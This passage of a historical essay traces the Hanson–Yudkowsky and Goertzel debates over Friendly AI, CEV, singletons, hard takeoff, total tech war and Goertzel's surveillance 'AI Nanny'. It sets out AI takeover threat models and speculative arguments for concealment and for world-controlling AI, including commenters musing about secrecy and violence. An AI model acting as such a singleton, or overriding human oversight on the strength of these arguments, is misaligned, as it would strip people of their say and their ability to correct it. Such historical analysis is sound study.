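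By this point Russell was describing general inspection and joint enforcement, which come close to the lasting global rules that Yudkowsky wanted. Shulman pointed out that Bostrom counted even a widely shared moral code as a singleton if it could spread and defend itself. Russell said that the world already had a singleton on that definition, and that nobody would object to keeping it. Chris, who expected a tyrant to capture any singleton eventually, feared something narrower than Bostrom's definition, a controller that nobody else can resist. Russell's hundred neighbours were a way to manage without such a controller.

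Shulman also argued that people who are unsure about morality should prefer a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can call back a wave of replicating settlers once it has left. This is the one-way hatch that Yudkowsky had described to Rovner, and both arguments have the same weakness, which is that whoever controls the singleton may not want to dissolve it.

Hanson was worried about the fight to create a singleton, so he did not defend the worlds that Yudkowsky found abhorrent. When Yudkowsky asked for his line of retreat, Hanson first answered that if he knew he was in a total war he would fight for himself or, failing that, for whoever most shared his values. Yudkowsky did not consider this a retreat. He compared it to the answer of a believer who, when asked to imagine that God does not exist, says he would try to ignore the void in his heart. He wanted Hanson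 to ask how people might avoid the war. He said that even a proposal to slow AI by regulation while people enhanced human intelligence would have been an improvement, though he was not recommending it.

Hanson gave a fuller answer the same day in "Stuck In Throat". He summarised Yudkowsky's position, which ended with the claim that if nobody can prevent all other attempts, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with an AI whose wishes its makers really know and have chosen with care. Hanson wrote that he did not disagree with this, but he could not accept the earlier steps, above all the idea that an AI's abilities might double in something like an hour. He added in the comments that if those steps were true, he "might well join your coalition".

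### What counts as a declaration of war

Hanson stood by the word "war". He wrote that if a team tells the world it is building an AI and plans for the AI to take over, that sounds like a declaration of total war on everybody else. He still thought so after granting that the team might seek the widest possible coalition, that its AI might not favour its makers, and that the team might feel forced into the plan because other projects would otherwise take over first.

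Yudkowsky replied by applying Hanson's definition of total war to himself. He did not think the world was committed to total victory over him. Nor did he think all his dealings with it were zero-sum, since he cooperated with it whenever he shopped at a supermarket. He favoured internal dissent and luxury. He admitted that surrendering to the world was unacceptable to him. But he wrote that in a total war somebody must eventually "stab someone in the throat", and that the Friendly AI project had not done so.

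Hanson thought it pointless to argue over exact words. He compared the situation to a man stepping on an ant. The man may hardly be trying and would not call it total war, but an ant that understood what was happening might. If the man made his intention obvious and had badly underestimated what the ant could do in return, he could be "in for a world of hurt". Similarly, if new AIs cannot take over the world easily, projects that announce a plan to do so could provoke serious conflict.

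Hanson's argument does not depend on whether a hard takeoff is possible. If it is possible, he accepts that somebody should try to be first with a friendly AI, although others may attack them for it. If it is not, the project gains nothing from its ambition, but announcing it can still frighten people. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is true, so they have to judge a project partly by what its members say they intend.

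Hanson's warning matters more for a project that others believe might succeed. In 2008 the Institute was tiny, and no government was going to attack it because of a blog post.

Another reader of *Singletons Rule OK* thought that nobody would have any reason to fight. If the AI treats outsiders the same as its makers, a coalition of one person is as good as a coalition of the whole world, so nobody gains by joining or loses by staying out. People who are sure the AI will be impartial might well accept this, but those who doubt its impartiality would have to decide whether to act while they still could.

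### Friendly projects and friendly products

In early December Hanson separated two dangers that he thought people were confusing. *Project friendliness* concerns whether a race to build new minds will produce winners and losers, and how the winners will treat the losers. *Product friendliness* concerns whether the new minds will cooperate with their makers or rebel. He expected failures of project friendliness to come mainly from the distrust that troubles all human cooperation. He expected failures of product friendliness to come mainly from poor judgment, with makers overestimating their control over their creations.

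Hanson had already muddled the terms once himself. In "Friendliness Factors", on 16 November, he listed factors that widen or narrow a winner's lead, using firms that compete to sell lawnmowers or phones as his example. He originally called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly, provided it did not kill people or order them about. Hanson apologised and reworded the post.

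Yudkowsky then agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. One was that competitors share information more readily if they have similar values and expect payoffs to grow smoothly, and less readily if each thinks of being first to "the Holy Grail". That is very close to Hanson's complaint about total tech war, because describing a race as all or nothing gives competitors a reason to stop helping each other.

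Hanson took his remedy for unfriendly projects from a board game called Imperial, which looks like a war game among the great powers of the First World War. The players are bankers who lend money to the powers, and whoever has lent a nation the most controls it. A player whose nation is threatened can fight, but may do better to buy control of the attacker. Hanson thought rival AI projects could likewise buy shares in each other.

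Suppose two projects have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100. If neither owns any of the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If each owns 40% of the other, the winner keeps 60 and the loser receives 40. Each side's average payoff is still 50, but the gap between winning and losing has shrunk from 100 to 20, so both have less reason to cut corners or sabotage their rival. Projects could also merge or agree to share information. Leaks and common technical standards would narrow the gap further, even if nobody planned it.

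But shares are worth something only while somebody can enforce them. If the winner's AI can overpower every court and army, the loser's 40% depends on the winner's goodwill, unless the parties wrote the division into the AI's goal beforehand. CEV can be seen as such a division, with an equal share for every living person. However, its programmers assign the shares without asking anyone, whereas Hanson's investors bargain and can refuse a bad deal.

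When Yudkowsky said that product friendliness was his main concern, Hanson addressed that too. He thought that if every project leader agreed the danger was very serious, they would take nearly enough care. They would isolate their creations, test their values and slow the work enough to follow what was happening. He was worried about the few most overconfident leaders. Designing a safe AI and advertising the design might persuade them, but Hanson suspected that prediction markets might do it better. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, so the price serves as a public forecast. Even a confident leader might find that forecast hard to dismiss. A market cannot pay anyone for correctly predicting the end of the world, but traders could still bet on earlier signs, such as whether an AI will fail a particular test.

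Hanson also saw a possible case for wider regulation, because a company that builds a creature that could be extremely destructive may collect most of the gains if the creature behaves well but bear only part of the losses if it doesn't.

### Whether an impartial goal is still the builder's own

By 11 December Yudkowsky was frustrated at having to repeat himself. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) listed his positions without defending them, and stated twice that the "good guys" do not put their own values into the AI. He called this the first, middle and last thing he ever said about Friendly AI. He wrote that setting up the AI's values through CEV was an "extremely meta operation", and that describing it as total war on humanity was neither fair nor accurate.

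He added that his most painful memories were of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and finally vanishing when nobody needed it any more. He thought it unjust to call this "a God to rule over us all". But he also believed he must not program even this picture into the AI, because it was only his own idea.

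Hanson began his reply by saying that a man can love at different levels. He can love Suzy, kind and pretty women in general, whichever woman a panel of judges picks for him, or the one picked by a process that some AI strategy has designed. In each case, the love is still his. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted an AI that loved the choices of a certain process. Hanson allowed that this "may well be a superior love", but Yudkowsky had still chosen it. Many people would not be grateful to be placed under it, Hanson wrote, and would see the attempt as "an act of war against them".

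Yudkowsky disliked the word "love", which suggested to him a direct taste for something. He said he was trying to be fair, and did not like everyone getting what they would want on reflection in the way he liked cookies. Returning to the pie example from "The Bedrock of Fairness", he argued that someone who volunteers to cut the pie into three equal shares has shown that he values fairness, but is not on the same moral level as someone who grabs the whole pie. By Hanson's reasoning, he said, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy, or claim that a person who chooses not to control you is controlling you.

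Washington was an awkward choice. A commenter pointed out that he had led a violent war of secession, helped replace the Articles of Confederation unlawfully, and then crushed the Whiskey Rebellion, in which farmers resisted the new government's taxes. His refusal of a crown may have been admirable, but many people had already fought him over the government he wanted.

Yudkowsky's pie example also answered only part of what Hanson had said. It shows why a fair divider's motives differ from a thief's, which bears on whether choosing a fair procedure is itself a way of ruling. But Hanson was mainly warning about how other people would react. If the others in the forest think a man is about to take the whole pie, they may attack him before he cuts it, however fair he means to be. The three people in the forest can at least watch the pie being cut, whereas most of the world could not inspect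 the AI and understand what they saw.

Another reader replied that CEV has a built-in shutdown. But the AI can find out that people object only after the team has switched it on, and people who want to prevent it from ever running will not wait until then.

The exchange then turned to secrecy. Yudkowsky had written that his argument would hold even if the AI took two years to rise instead of a week. Hanson replied that if outsiders noticed it after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". His claim about security is reasonable, but in making it he conceded that outsiders might try to stop the project and treated concealment as the way to deal with them.

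One later commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* asked what the team would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the others added some favourite principle to CEV. Another replied that companies such as Apple keep secrets fairly well with confidentiality agreements. A third thought that a programmer who cared enough about CEV to keep it secret would also care enough to kill to prevent a mistake in it. A fourth expected any group that disliked the project to start a rival one and leave safety for later, to finish first. These were blog readers speculating, and nobody at the Institute proposed violence. But the commenters had accepted that the whole future was at stake, and they soon began to think the way Hanson had described in "Total Tech Wars".

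### The ring of power

On 15 December Yudkowsky published "Not Taking Over the World", which opens by complaining that Hanson, his "esteemed co-blogger", had accused him of trying to take over the world. He thought the accusation missed how strange the situation would be. If there were a hard takeoff and the AI's makers were skilled enough to specify its goal, he argued, it would take them some work to find a way *not* to take over the world. So he asked Hanson what he would do if someone handed him unlimited power.

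Yudkowsky argued that doing nothing is also a choice, because it leaves sick people sick and lets dying people die. He did not call it wicked, but he did not think it was the best use of such power. Someone who refuses to act for fear of destroying the world has done the right thing, and it stretches ordinary language to say that he has taken over the world.

He then ruled out the usual excuses for someone with unlimited power. Such a person does not need to crush his enemies or watch them for signs of revolt, so he is a tyrant if he does. Nor can he say that the AI is a new person with its own interests who will trade with humanity, because he could have built a machine with no feelings or interests at all. He can leave the decision to others, but he is responsible for that choice too.

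The thought experiment is good at showing what a person values, but it is less useful against Hanson's warning. Hanson worried that building an AI to take over the world would provoke others to war, and the thought experiment rules that out by assuming the person has unlimited power.

Hanson imagined a dozen people standing around a ring of power on a pedestal, in a situation where he believes that whoever takes it first becomes invincible. When they cannot make a deal and somebody is about to grab the ring, he would grab it himself if he thought he would use it better than that person. He accepts that others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reaches it. So when Hanson calls something an act of war, he does not necessarily mean that it is wrong, since he would commit one himself if he really were in that position.

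Yudkowsky answered that Hanson already had the ring, and pressed him for an alternative, since Hanson did not seem satisfied with the Institute's plan. Hanson said he had not meant to express dissatisfaction. He thought somebody should be working on such plans even if the chance of needing one was rather small, and he approved of Yudkowsky doing it. His only objection was that if enough people overestimated that chance, they would take attention away from scenarios that needed it more. He felt much the same about global warming, which he considered real and worth serious attention but too large a distraction from other future problems.

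That position is much milder than "Total Tech Wars" might suggest. It is consistent with Hanson's warning about war, but it shows that he was not calling the Institute's goal wicked or asking anyone to stop.

Yudkowsky tried once more, asking what Hanson would tell the economist Tyler Cowen if Cowen had the ring and wanted advice. Hanson recommended "no sudden moves" and very careful thought. He would not guess the conclusion, because if he already knew it he would not need to do the thinking. He then asked whether Yudkowsky could put off his problem until it arose, since working out an answer in advance took a lot of effort for something so unlikely. Yudkowsky thought there might be no time to think afterwards, so even this small disagreement depended on how fast an AI would rise.

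Readers of the post doubted that any use of the ring would satisfy everybody. Billy Brown observed that giving each individual whatever he wants destroys every collectivist and traditional way of life, and that people who value those ways will curse you for it. A later reader, Uni, proposed redesigning everyone's mind so that they would approve. Another reader replied that the fair test is what people would say about the plan if you told them now. Hanson's argument relies on the same test, because the people who might resist a project are those living before it succeeds.

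### Law and trade instead of shared values

After the 2008 debate, Hanson also developed a positive view of how people could live safely alongside much more capable minds. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson 2009) begins by reporting that most of his undergraduates wanted future robots to be weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop he had just attended after the Singularity Summit, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that giving robots the right values was very important. He thought the experts were more generous than the students but still missed the main point.

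Hanson thought people should judge robots as they would judge a new country if they had to leave their own. They would ask whether they could make a living there, whether it sold things they wanted cheaply, and whether it kept theft and violence in check. They would probably not study surveys of what its people value. He thought that while robots are not yet vastly more capable than humans, the best ones to have are able, law-abiding partners, and that their goals matter little if they pursue them mainly through trade.

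Hanson expected that once robots were far more capable than humans, people would have few skills to offer and would be more like retirees living abroad on their savings, who need the locals to respect their property. He thought robots would do this best if they kept peace among themselves under the same law that protected humans, and that people could then live comfortably, though without a central role.

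In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson explained why strong robots might leave weak humans alone. If the strong join together to rob or exterminate one small group, doing the same to the next becomes easier, and each of the strong has more reason to fear becoming a victim later. A group with many ties to the rest of society is especially risky to attack. Its members hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest other victims instead. Destroying them also harms everyone who deals with them.

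Hanson's condition was that robots stay well integrated into society and gain power gradually and peacefully. His mechanism needs many robots with reason to fear one another, because a singleton can break the law without becoming the next victim. One commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* asked what happens if the robots want to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that a fair market survives only where the law prevents anyone from centralising power. Law and trade are therefore an alternative to Friendly AI if robots gain power slowly, but they offer little protection in the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's answer for that case remained the one he gave in 2008, that he might join the coalition.

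Others found the legal argument more persuasive than they had expected. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* came partly round to Hanson's view, having started from the assumption that laws would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were. On a simple calculation, a powerful creature robs a human whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the human might produce with it. Another LessWrong post accepted that law matters more than values between people who each want good things for themselves, but argued that this understates the value of a machine that wants good things for *you*. Trading with the world economy is worth a good deal, it said, but would be worth far more if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing you.

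Hanson made a similar case against the philosopher David Chalmers, who had written about the dangers of machines more capable than people. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he traced the fear of robots with different values to an evolved fear of strangers. Humans acquired that fear, he argued, when they could keep peace only with people they knew, and they have since learned to live with very different people through trade, contract, law and treaties. In his view, others have to be similar enough to use these methods, but they don't have to share our values.

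In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict*, Hanson (2012) agreed with Chalmers that mental capacities would probably increase vastly within centuries and that more capable minds would come into conflict with less capable ones. But he saw these as ordinary conflicts between generations. Children are at the mercy of adults, and old people are in a weak bargaining position as their abilities fall and later generations outdo them. The comparison suits a gradual change, in which each generation spends decades living alongside the next, better than a change that takes a week.

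Hanson has kept to this view. *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, on Richard Hanania's site, introduces a podcast in which he argued that a fast AI takeoff was highly unlikely to end the world, and lists *Prefer Law to Values* first among his main writings on the subject. When impressive chatbots appeared, Hanson restated his case on his blog. He wrote that large parts of the existing world had grown together during the rise of humans, farming and industry, whereas Yudkowsky feared that one tiny part would suddenly exterminate the rest. From past trends, he expected the next great transition to take about ten years, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to show whether AI systems were doing what their makers intended. He also found it an odd moment for alarm, because the chatbots were so unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that Yudkowsky had warned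 about.

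## Ben Goertzel: a small group should not settle the future in advance

Goertzel agreed with Hanson that the change would be gradual enough for ordinary testing, but unlike Hanson he was trying to build the machines himself. He wanted to raise simple AIs, watch how their goals held up, and only then decide, with many other people, what to do about superintelligence. His main complaint was that the Institute's researchers were too sure of their conclusions before anyone had done the experiments. He also thought a tiny team should not settle such questions alone.

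### Joy, growth and choice

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked how people could improve the odds of a good future once technology had changed the nature of life and mind. He called any such change, fast or slow, a "Transcension". He wrote the essay that February, before CEV appeared, so it deals with Yudkowsky's earlier idea that an AI should be "humane", meaning it should have the qualities people wish they had.

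Goertzel's own standard was the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice". He built it in stages. An AI told only to maximise happiness might fill the universe with one endless wave of pleasure and leave no minds or lives in it. So he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that maximised happiness and growth would have little reason to keep humans, who are far from maximally happy and, he wrote, "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added choice, which lets beings decide their own destiny even if they choose misery or stagnation.

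Nobody can maximise three things at once, so somebody has to weight them. Suppose the AI scores each future as aH + bG + cC, where H, G and C stand for happiness, growth and choice. People who want to remain human are fairly safe if c is large, but if it is small, enough happiness and growth elsewhere will outweigh their wishes. When two beings want incompatible things, Goertzel would side with the one whose choice adds more happiness and growth to the universe, and in many conflicts between a superintelligence and a human, that could presumably be the superintelligence. He considered putting choice first and using the other two only to settle conflicts, but decided against it because everybody might then retreat into private video games forever.

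Whoever sets a, b and c decides a good deal about everyone's future. Goertzel hoped that the guiding principle "won't be chosen by any one person" and would come from a broad group. He wasn't sure about Hibbard's proposal to use American-style democracy, but he opposed a "tiny research team taking such a matter into its own hands". He did not name the Institute in that sentence, and he left for another essay the question of how a broad group might decide.

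### His objections to a humane AI

Yudkowsky read a draft and told Goertzel that it did not do his theory justice. They talked it over, but Goertzel was still not certain he understood it, so he aimed his objections at a theory that he had described in his own terms, "Humane AI". He acknowledged that Friendly AI might have answers to some of them.

One objection was that different ways of adding up people's wishes might give different results, so a programmer would have to choose the method. Cederborg later found this problem in one bargaining rule.

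Goertzel also doubted that he would like the result. Most people think that belief in God is a good part of human nature, so a humane AI would presumably keep it. Goertzel thought the belief did more harm than good and considered it his ethical duty not to pass it on to an AI. He wrote that one could count only what people would wish if they were wiser, but somebody would then have to define "wiser" by a standard that doesn't come from people's wishes. CEV was Yudkowsky's later attempt to solve this problem.

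Goertzel acknowledged that his objection raised the question of who he was to judge most of humanity wrong. He answered that most people had once accepted slavery. Yudkowsky thought this kind of history should make programmers wary of their own convictions. On this point, Goertzel was more willing than Yudkowsky to let a builder's values override the majority's.

Goertzel's "essential complaint" was technical. He strongly suspected that an AI that kept rewriting itself would lose both specific rules, such as "Don't kill humans", and anything as messy as humaneness. He expected a short, abstract principle to last longer, especially one that tends to arise in many kinds of complex system, as he believed growth and choice do. He admitted that this was a bet and wanted to test it on simple self-modifying AIs. If he was right, the Institute's plan would fail even if everyone thought it fair.

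But his principle offers humans less protection than Yudkowsky's. Goertzel wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of joy, growth and choice mattered more to him than whether the human race survived for millions of years. He added that he had immense affection for humanity and would never act against his own species. Still, his priorities would do little to reassure somebody who feared that a few programmers would gamble with human survival.

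### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

Goertzel saw two serious options. "AI Buddha" was a self-improving AI built on Voluntary Joyous Growth and allowed to become vastly superintelligent. "AI Big Brother", which he also called the Singularity Steward, was an AI somewhat smarter than humans that would keep the human world roughly as it was and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. He preferred AI Buddha but thought it riskier.

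The Steward would analyse surveillance data from the whole world to find people who were plotting against the established order or thinking their way towards forbidden inventions. It might scan human brains in real time. Goertzel could imagine it altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers to stop them from launching a singularity according to their "pet theories", and he called this acting "in a fascistic way". But he also thought people might live very well under it, in small city-states of like-minded residents, free from poverty and attack. The Steward would study riskier technologies slowly, with selected scientists, and would move towards a Transcension only if the vast majority of humans agreed.

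Goertzel disliked the Steward because it conflicted with growth, choice and happiness. But he thought it might be the best option if researchers could not soon work out what repeated self-improvement would do to an AI. He was more worried about who would build it, most likely a power bloc pursuing its own interests. He saw only two ways to get a good Steward. Either the world's politics would have to become more rational and ethical first, or "a relatively small group of individuals" with good aims would have to build it and put it into operation. The group might be an international team of scientists, or people working within the United Nations or a national government.

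That is hard to reconcile with his objection to a tiny research team. Elsewhere in the essay he said AI had a practical advantage over improving human brains, because a small group could build it and change the world whatever most people thought, while a programme to improve brains would need the population's support. He hoped to narrow the gap between the builders and everyone else with a "Global Brain", an AI that would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them and feed the results back. The Steward would then draw on humanity's thinking, but a group with money, computers and good intentions would still have to build it.

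His discussion of research politics was more democratic. Plans that more people accept are more likely to succeed, he argued, so a researcher should prefer a version that lets everyone who wishes to do so carry on living as they do now. Unfortunately he doubted that anyone could guarantee this after a Transcension. That left researchers with three choices:

- They could lie and promise the guarantee anyway.
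- They could try to persuade people that the rewards justified the risk.
- They could go ahead against most people's will.

Goertzel chose persuasion because only persuasion respected free choice. He was optimistic, since people had eventually accepted nearly every earlier technology. He did not say what researchers should do if the public listened carefully and still refused, and his closing plan does not say either. Under that plan, researchers would study early AIs, present their findings to the human race and educate as many people as possible. They would then build either a Steward or a self-improving AI, depending on how dangerous the self-improving AI looked, but he never said who would judge the danger.

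### The Scary Idea

By 2010 the argument had become more personal. When Goertzel blogged about the AI project he was working on, readers influenced by the Institute replied that they hoped it would fail, because an AI without a proof of Friendliness would kill everybody. One compared going ahead to committing the Holocaust, though Goertzel thought this commenter probably had no direct tie to the Institute. His reply, also published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, argued against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

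Goertzel complained that he had never found a clear statement of the argument, so he put one together himself. He divided it into four premises and commented on each.

1. *A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.* Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. But he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage a mind from crushing others.
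2. *Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values may soon drift to something with no respect for them.* He thought human values were fairly robust, because they had changed many times and already took many forms.
3. *Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.* He thought a hard takeoff possible, but expected a gradual approach to the point where one could begin.
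4. *A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AI that does not respect humans' right to exist.* He had no strong view of the odds. They would depend on features of the AI that researchers could discover only by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. Together, the premises also make a strong case for leaving the work to one cautious team. If any advanced experiment might suddenly get out of control, every other builder is a danger to everyone, publishing useful designs is reckless, and only people who have already solved the problem in theory should build an AI. Without a sudden takeoff, many groups can build limited AIs, see what goes wrong and correct it, and nobody has to choose humanity's permanent goal in advance.

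Goertzel doubted that anybody could supply the proof in any case. A proof about a machine in the real world depends on the laws of physics, which scientists may revise, and on an exact definition of "safe", which nobody has. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its goals provably intact, but it would need far too much computing power. He expected any practical AI to be somewhat unpredictable. He also asked who would decide whether the assumptions behind a proof were reasonable, the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Institute itself. That question and his remark about an "elite group" are the closest he comes in the post to complaining about the Institute's authority.

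Several readers defended the premises in comments on LessWrong, the community site that Yudkowsky had started. One said that Goertzel had misunderstood the problem with fragile values. This reader thought the main danger was that programmers would underestimate how hard values are to write down and settle for a crude substitute, rather than that nearly correct values would drift. Another accepted that human values had survived great changes, but compared them to a mountain, which is robust to weather but not to "falling into the sun". The earlier changes took generations, he pointed out, whereas an AI might remake the world in weeks.

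A reader also objected to Goertzel's remark that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. The reader assigned a value of 0 to stopping to work on theory, 1 to a successful AI, and −1,000,000 to human extinction. If carrying on brings a 1% chance of extinction, its expected value is about −9,999. If Goertzel gives the Scary Idea only a 1% chance of being right, the risk falls to one in 10,000, but the expected value of carrying on is still about −99.

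Someone else replied that this resembled Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. The reader's calculation also assumes that stopping is safe, but if a careful builder stops and a careless one carries on, the chance of extinction may go up. Goertzel had similar reasons for not waiting: people die every day of diseases that an advanced AI might cure, and he thought humanity might need AI to survive other new technologies. The calculation leaves out both of these dangers of delay, so it supports the claim that a small risk can matter greatly, but not the claim that a halt would reduce that risk.

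### Open development and the careless builder

Goertzel proposed that researchers begin by building artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers, video game characters and robot maids, and study the ethics of these systems as closely as their intelligence. They would develop a theory from what they saw. Humanity could then use the theory to decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. His OpenCog project was already open-source.

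He conceded that this would give opportunities to "nasty people", who might use early AIs for destruction or rush to build a superhuman one. He worried about them a lot more than about a hard takeoff.

A LessWrong commenter explained why that admission was a serious problem for open development. Suppose a team publishes its AI's code or lets someone steal it. The AI improves by designing a successor, checking that the successor has the same values, and handing over control. A single AI can take its time over the checks, but if several are racing, "whichever one proceeds least cautiously wins." For example, suppose two teams start with the same published code and need ten rounds of improvement. If one spends a month checking each round and the other spends a day, the faster team finishes in ten days, when the slower one still has more than nine months to go.

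But secrecy does not solve this problem by itself. Another commenter thought that a team with too little rigour would probably cause a disaster, while a team with too much would lose to somebody less careful. A third pointed out that the companies and security agencies most likely to build an AI already published little, so outsiders had no idea what precautions they took. If that is right, keeping one small nonprofit's code secret does little to slow the strongest competitors. A commenter also quoted Hanson, who thought a provably friendly design had only a remote chance of restraining an AI after a very local takeoff. He thought such a design was even less likely to come from a small team that kept its work secret to avoid helping reckless rivals.

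Some readers wondered whether Goertzel's "nasty people" were really separate from the Scary Idea, since it takes only one idiot to continue after everyone else has stopped. Another reader defended the distinction with an example from nuclear physics. Governments can try to control who has nuclear weapons if the danger is their use in war, but if the first nuclear reaction will set fire to the atmosphere, nobody must start one, no matter who is in charge. Goertzel mainly feared misuse, which gives the public a reason to watch whoever has the technology. The Institute mainly feared that the technology would escape everyone's control, and public supervision is little help against that unless the supervisors can stop the work altogether.

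One commenter had a more ordinary fear, that engineers would succeed in building an AI that did exactly what they told it. It would help its makers and sponsors, "but all the other humans in the world—not so much." Open code offers some protection because other people can build their own AIs. It does not give everyone an equal say, since few people can run a large AI project even with the code. In his post, Goertzel has humanity "collectively" choosing the next steps, but he does not describe any vote, institution or right of refusal for doing so.

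The readers also disagreed about whether the Institute still meant to build the first superintelligence. One said it only wanted to make sure the first was Friendly, whoever built it. Another quoted an older statement of the Institute's mission: "build a Friendly AI. That's us." A third suspected that its members had begun by wanting to be first because they could not trust other people, and had later realised that they could not trust themselves to get it right either. Goertzel objected to being told that he should stop, but not to the Institute's existence or most of its activities.

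### The exchange with Muehlhauser

Goertzel still stood by the post when he and Muehlhauser returned to it in March 2012. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had promised Goertzel a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea but had not produced one. Muehlhauser admitted that there was no clear, formal statement of the Institute's main positions and said he had the same complaint. He wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written one ten years earlier.

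Instead, he offered a recent paper he had co-written. It argued that human-level AI might well arrive before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI might follow, and that an uncontrolled rise could destroy everything people value. Goertzel mostly agreed with it, but said it did not argue for the Scary Idea. He accepted that an AI *could* destroy everything, but not that an AI without a proof of safety was almost certain to do so.

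They also disagreed about whether an AI would keep a foolish goal. Goertzel imagined a superintelligence that wanted to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He suspected such a mind could not exist in practice, because real minds are only partly driven by explicit goals, and a mind that interacted freely with the world would drift towards more sensible goals. Muehlhauser replied that the machine would have no reason to change its goal, since by its own standard the universe should be full of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for his view, but said the Institute had no rigorous argument that such a machine was possible.

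Goertzel put his faith in upbringing. He estimated that OpenCog's design was about half implemented, and he expected the finished system to be like a child with very uneven abilities, which people would teach much as parents teach children. A community of teachers can correct the programmers' mistakes if experience tends to improve a mind's goals. But if an AI keeps whatever goal it starts with, teaching may only make it better at pursuing that goal.

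Near the end of the dialogue, Goertzel remarked that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is enough to justify starting even a large project, whereas stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or widespread hysteria. He thought his own intuitions were enough to attract people to OpenCog, and the Institute's were not enough to shut it down. Most research does start this way, but the custom makes sense mainly because failed projects usually harm few people besides those who took them on. The custom also protects a small team that wants to build a Friendly AI without consulting anybody. Goertzel could argue that such a team was probably mistaken, but on this principle he could not easily say that it had no right to try.

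### A nanny for the whole world

In 2012 Goertzel also published a paper on whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The Nanny was a more developed version of his Steward, with the same worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because it would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work.

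Goertzel justified the Nanny as protection against the destructive uses of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and as a way to gain time. The Nanny was not to raise its own intelligence quickly. It was to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel presented it as a possibility that deserved serious thought and did not urge anyone to start building it.

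These limits make the proposal more consistent with his earlier objections than it first appears. The Nanny would postpone the choice of humanity's permanent future, and the majority of living people would have some influence over what it did in the meantime. But its builders would still decide which technologies it should forbid and how it should learn what the majority opposed. Once it controlled the robots, people who disagreed with its reading of their wishes would have no obvious way to overrule it. Somebody would also have to decide which more intelligent AI takes over at the deadline.

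Goertzel objected to fixing a superintelligence's goal before experiments had shown how such minds behave. He did not object to every world controller, or even to every small group that might build one. Yudkowsky came somewhat closer to Goertzel's position when he stopped recommending CEV for a first AI. By then both were considering a powerful but restricted AI that would buy time, but they still differed over whether its builders could safely learn by trial and error while developing it.

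Goertzel has since put more effort into spreading control. In 2017 he helped to found SingularityNET, a network on which different developers can offer AI services without one company owning the whole system. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, he argued, much as he had in 2010, that uncertainty about superintelligence does not justify near-certainty of extinction, and again favoured open, decentralised development. Yudkowsky was by then asking governments to stop everyone, including his own former colleagues, from building a superintelligence. Their disagreement had shifted from whether one careful team should build it first to whether anyone should be allowed to build it.

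## Goertzel's alternatives: coherent aggregated volition and its variants

Goertzel also tried to work out how a superintelligence could take its goal from everybody. In March 2010 he proposed coherent aggregated volition (CAV), which combines people's present goals and beliefs into one consistent set instead of predicting what they would come to want. He thought it kept much of the spirit of CEV and was simple enough to prototype with existing software. He had suggested a different change to CEV in 2005. In 2012 he recast CAV as a process that people would carry out mainly by talking to each other.

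### Fred, Steve and Susie

In 2004, Yudkowsky used the example of Fred, who has decided to murder Steve, to illustrate extrapolation. Fred says Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped, but the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concluded that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve, and called this a medium-distance extrapolation.

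*Coherent Aggregated Volition*, a 2010 blog post by Goertzel, adapts Yudkowsky's murder example, keeping his wording but making it about marriage. Fred has decided to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. The AI finds that he considers sex appeal a bad reason to marry and hopes to outgrow lust altogether, and that Susie reminds him of his mother. If that attraction faded, Fred would be disgusted with his earlier self, so by the same reasoning his volition does not include marrying Susie. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that told him what he really wanted and then tried to impose it on him, and he supposed that most people would feel the same.

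The change is effective partly because a murder has a victim. Readers want somebody to stop Fred for Steve's sake, so they may not look closely at the AI's reasons. Nobody needs to stop a wedding, which leaves only the AI's claim to know Fred's mind better than he does. Yudkowsky had also tried to set the victim aside. He wrote that he would never murder Steve in any case and was asking only whether doing so would count as helping Fred, a question the wedding tests better.

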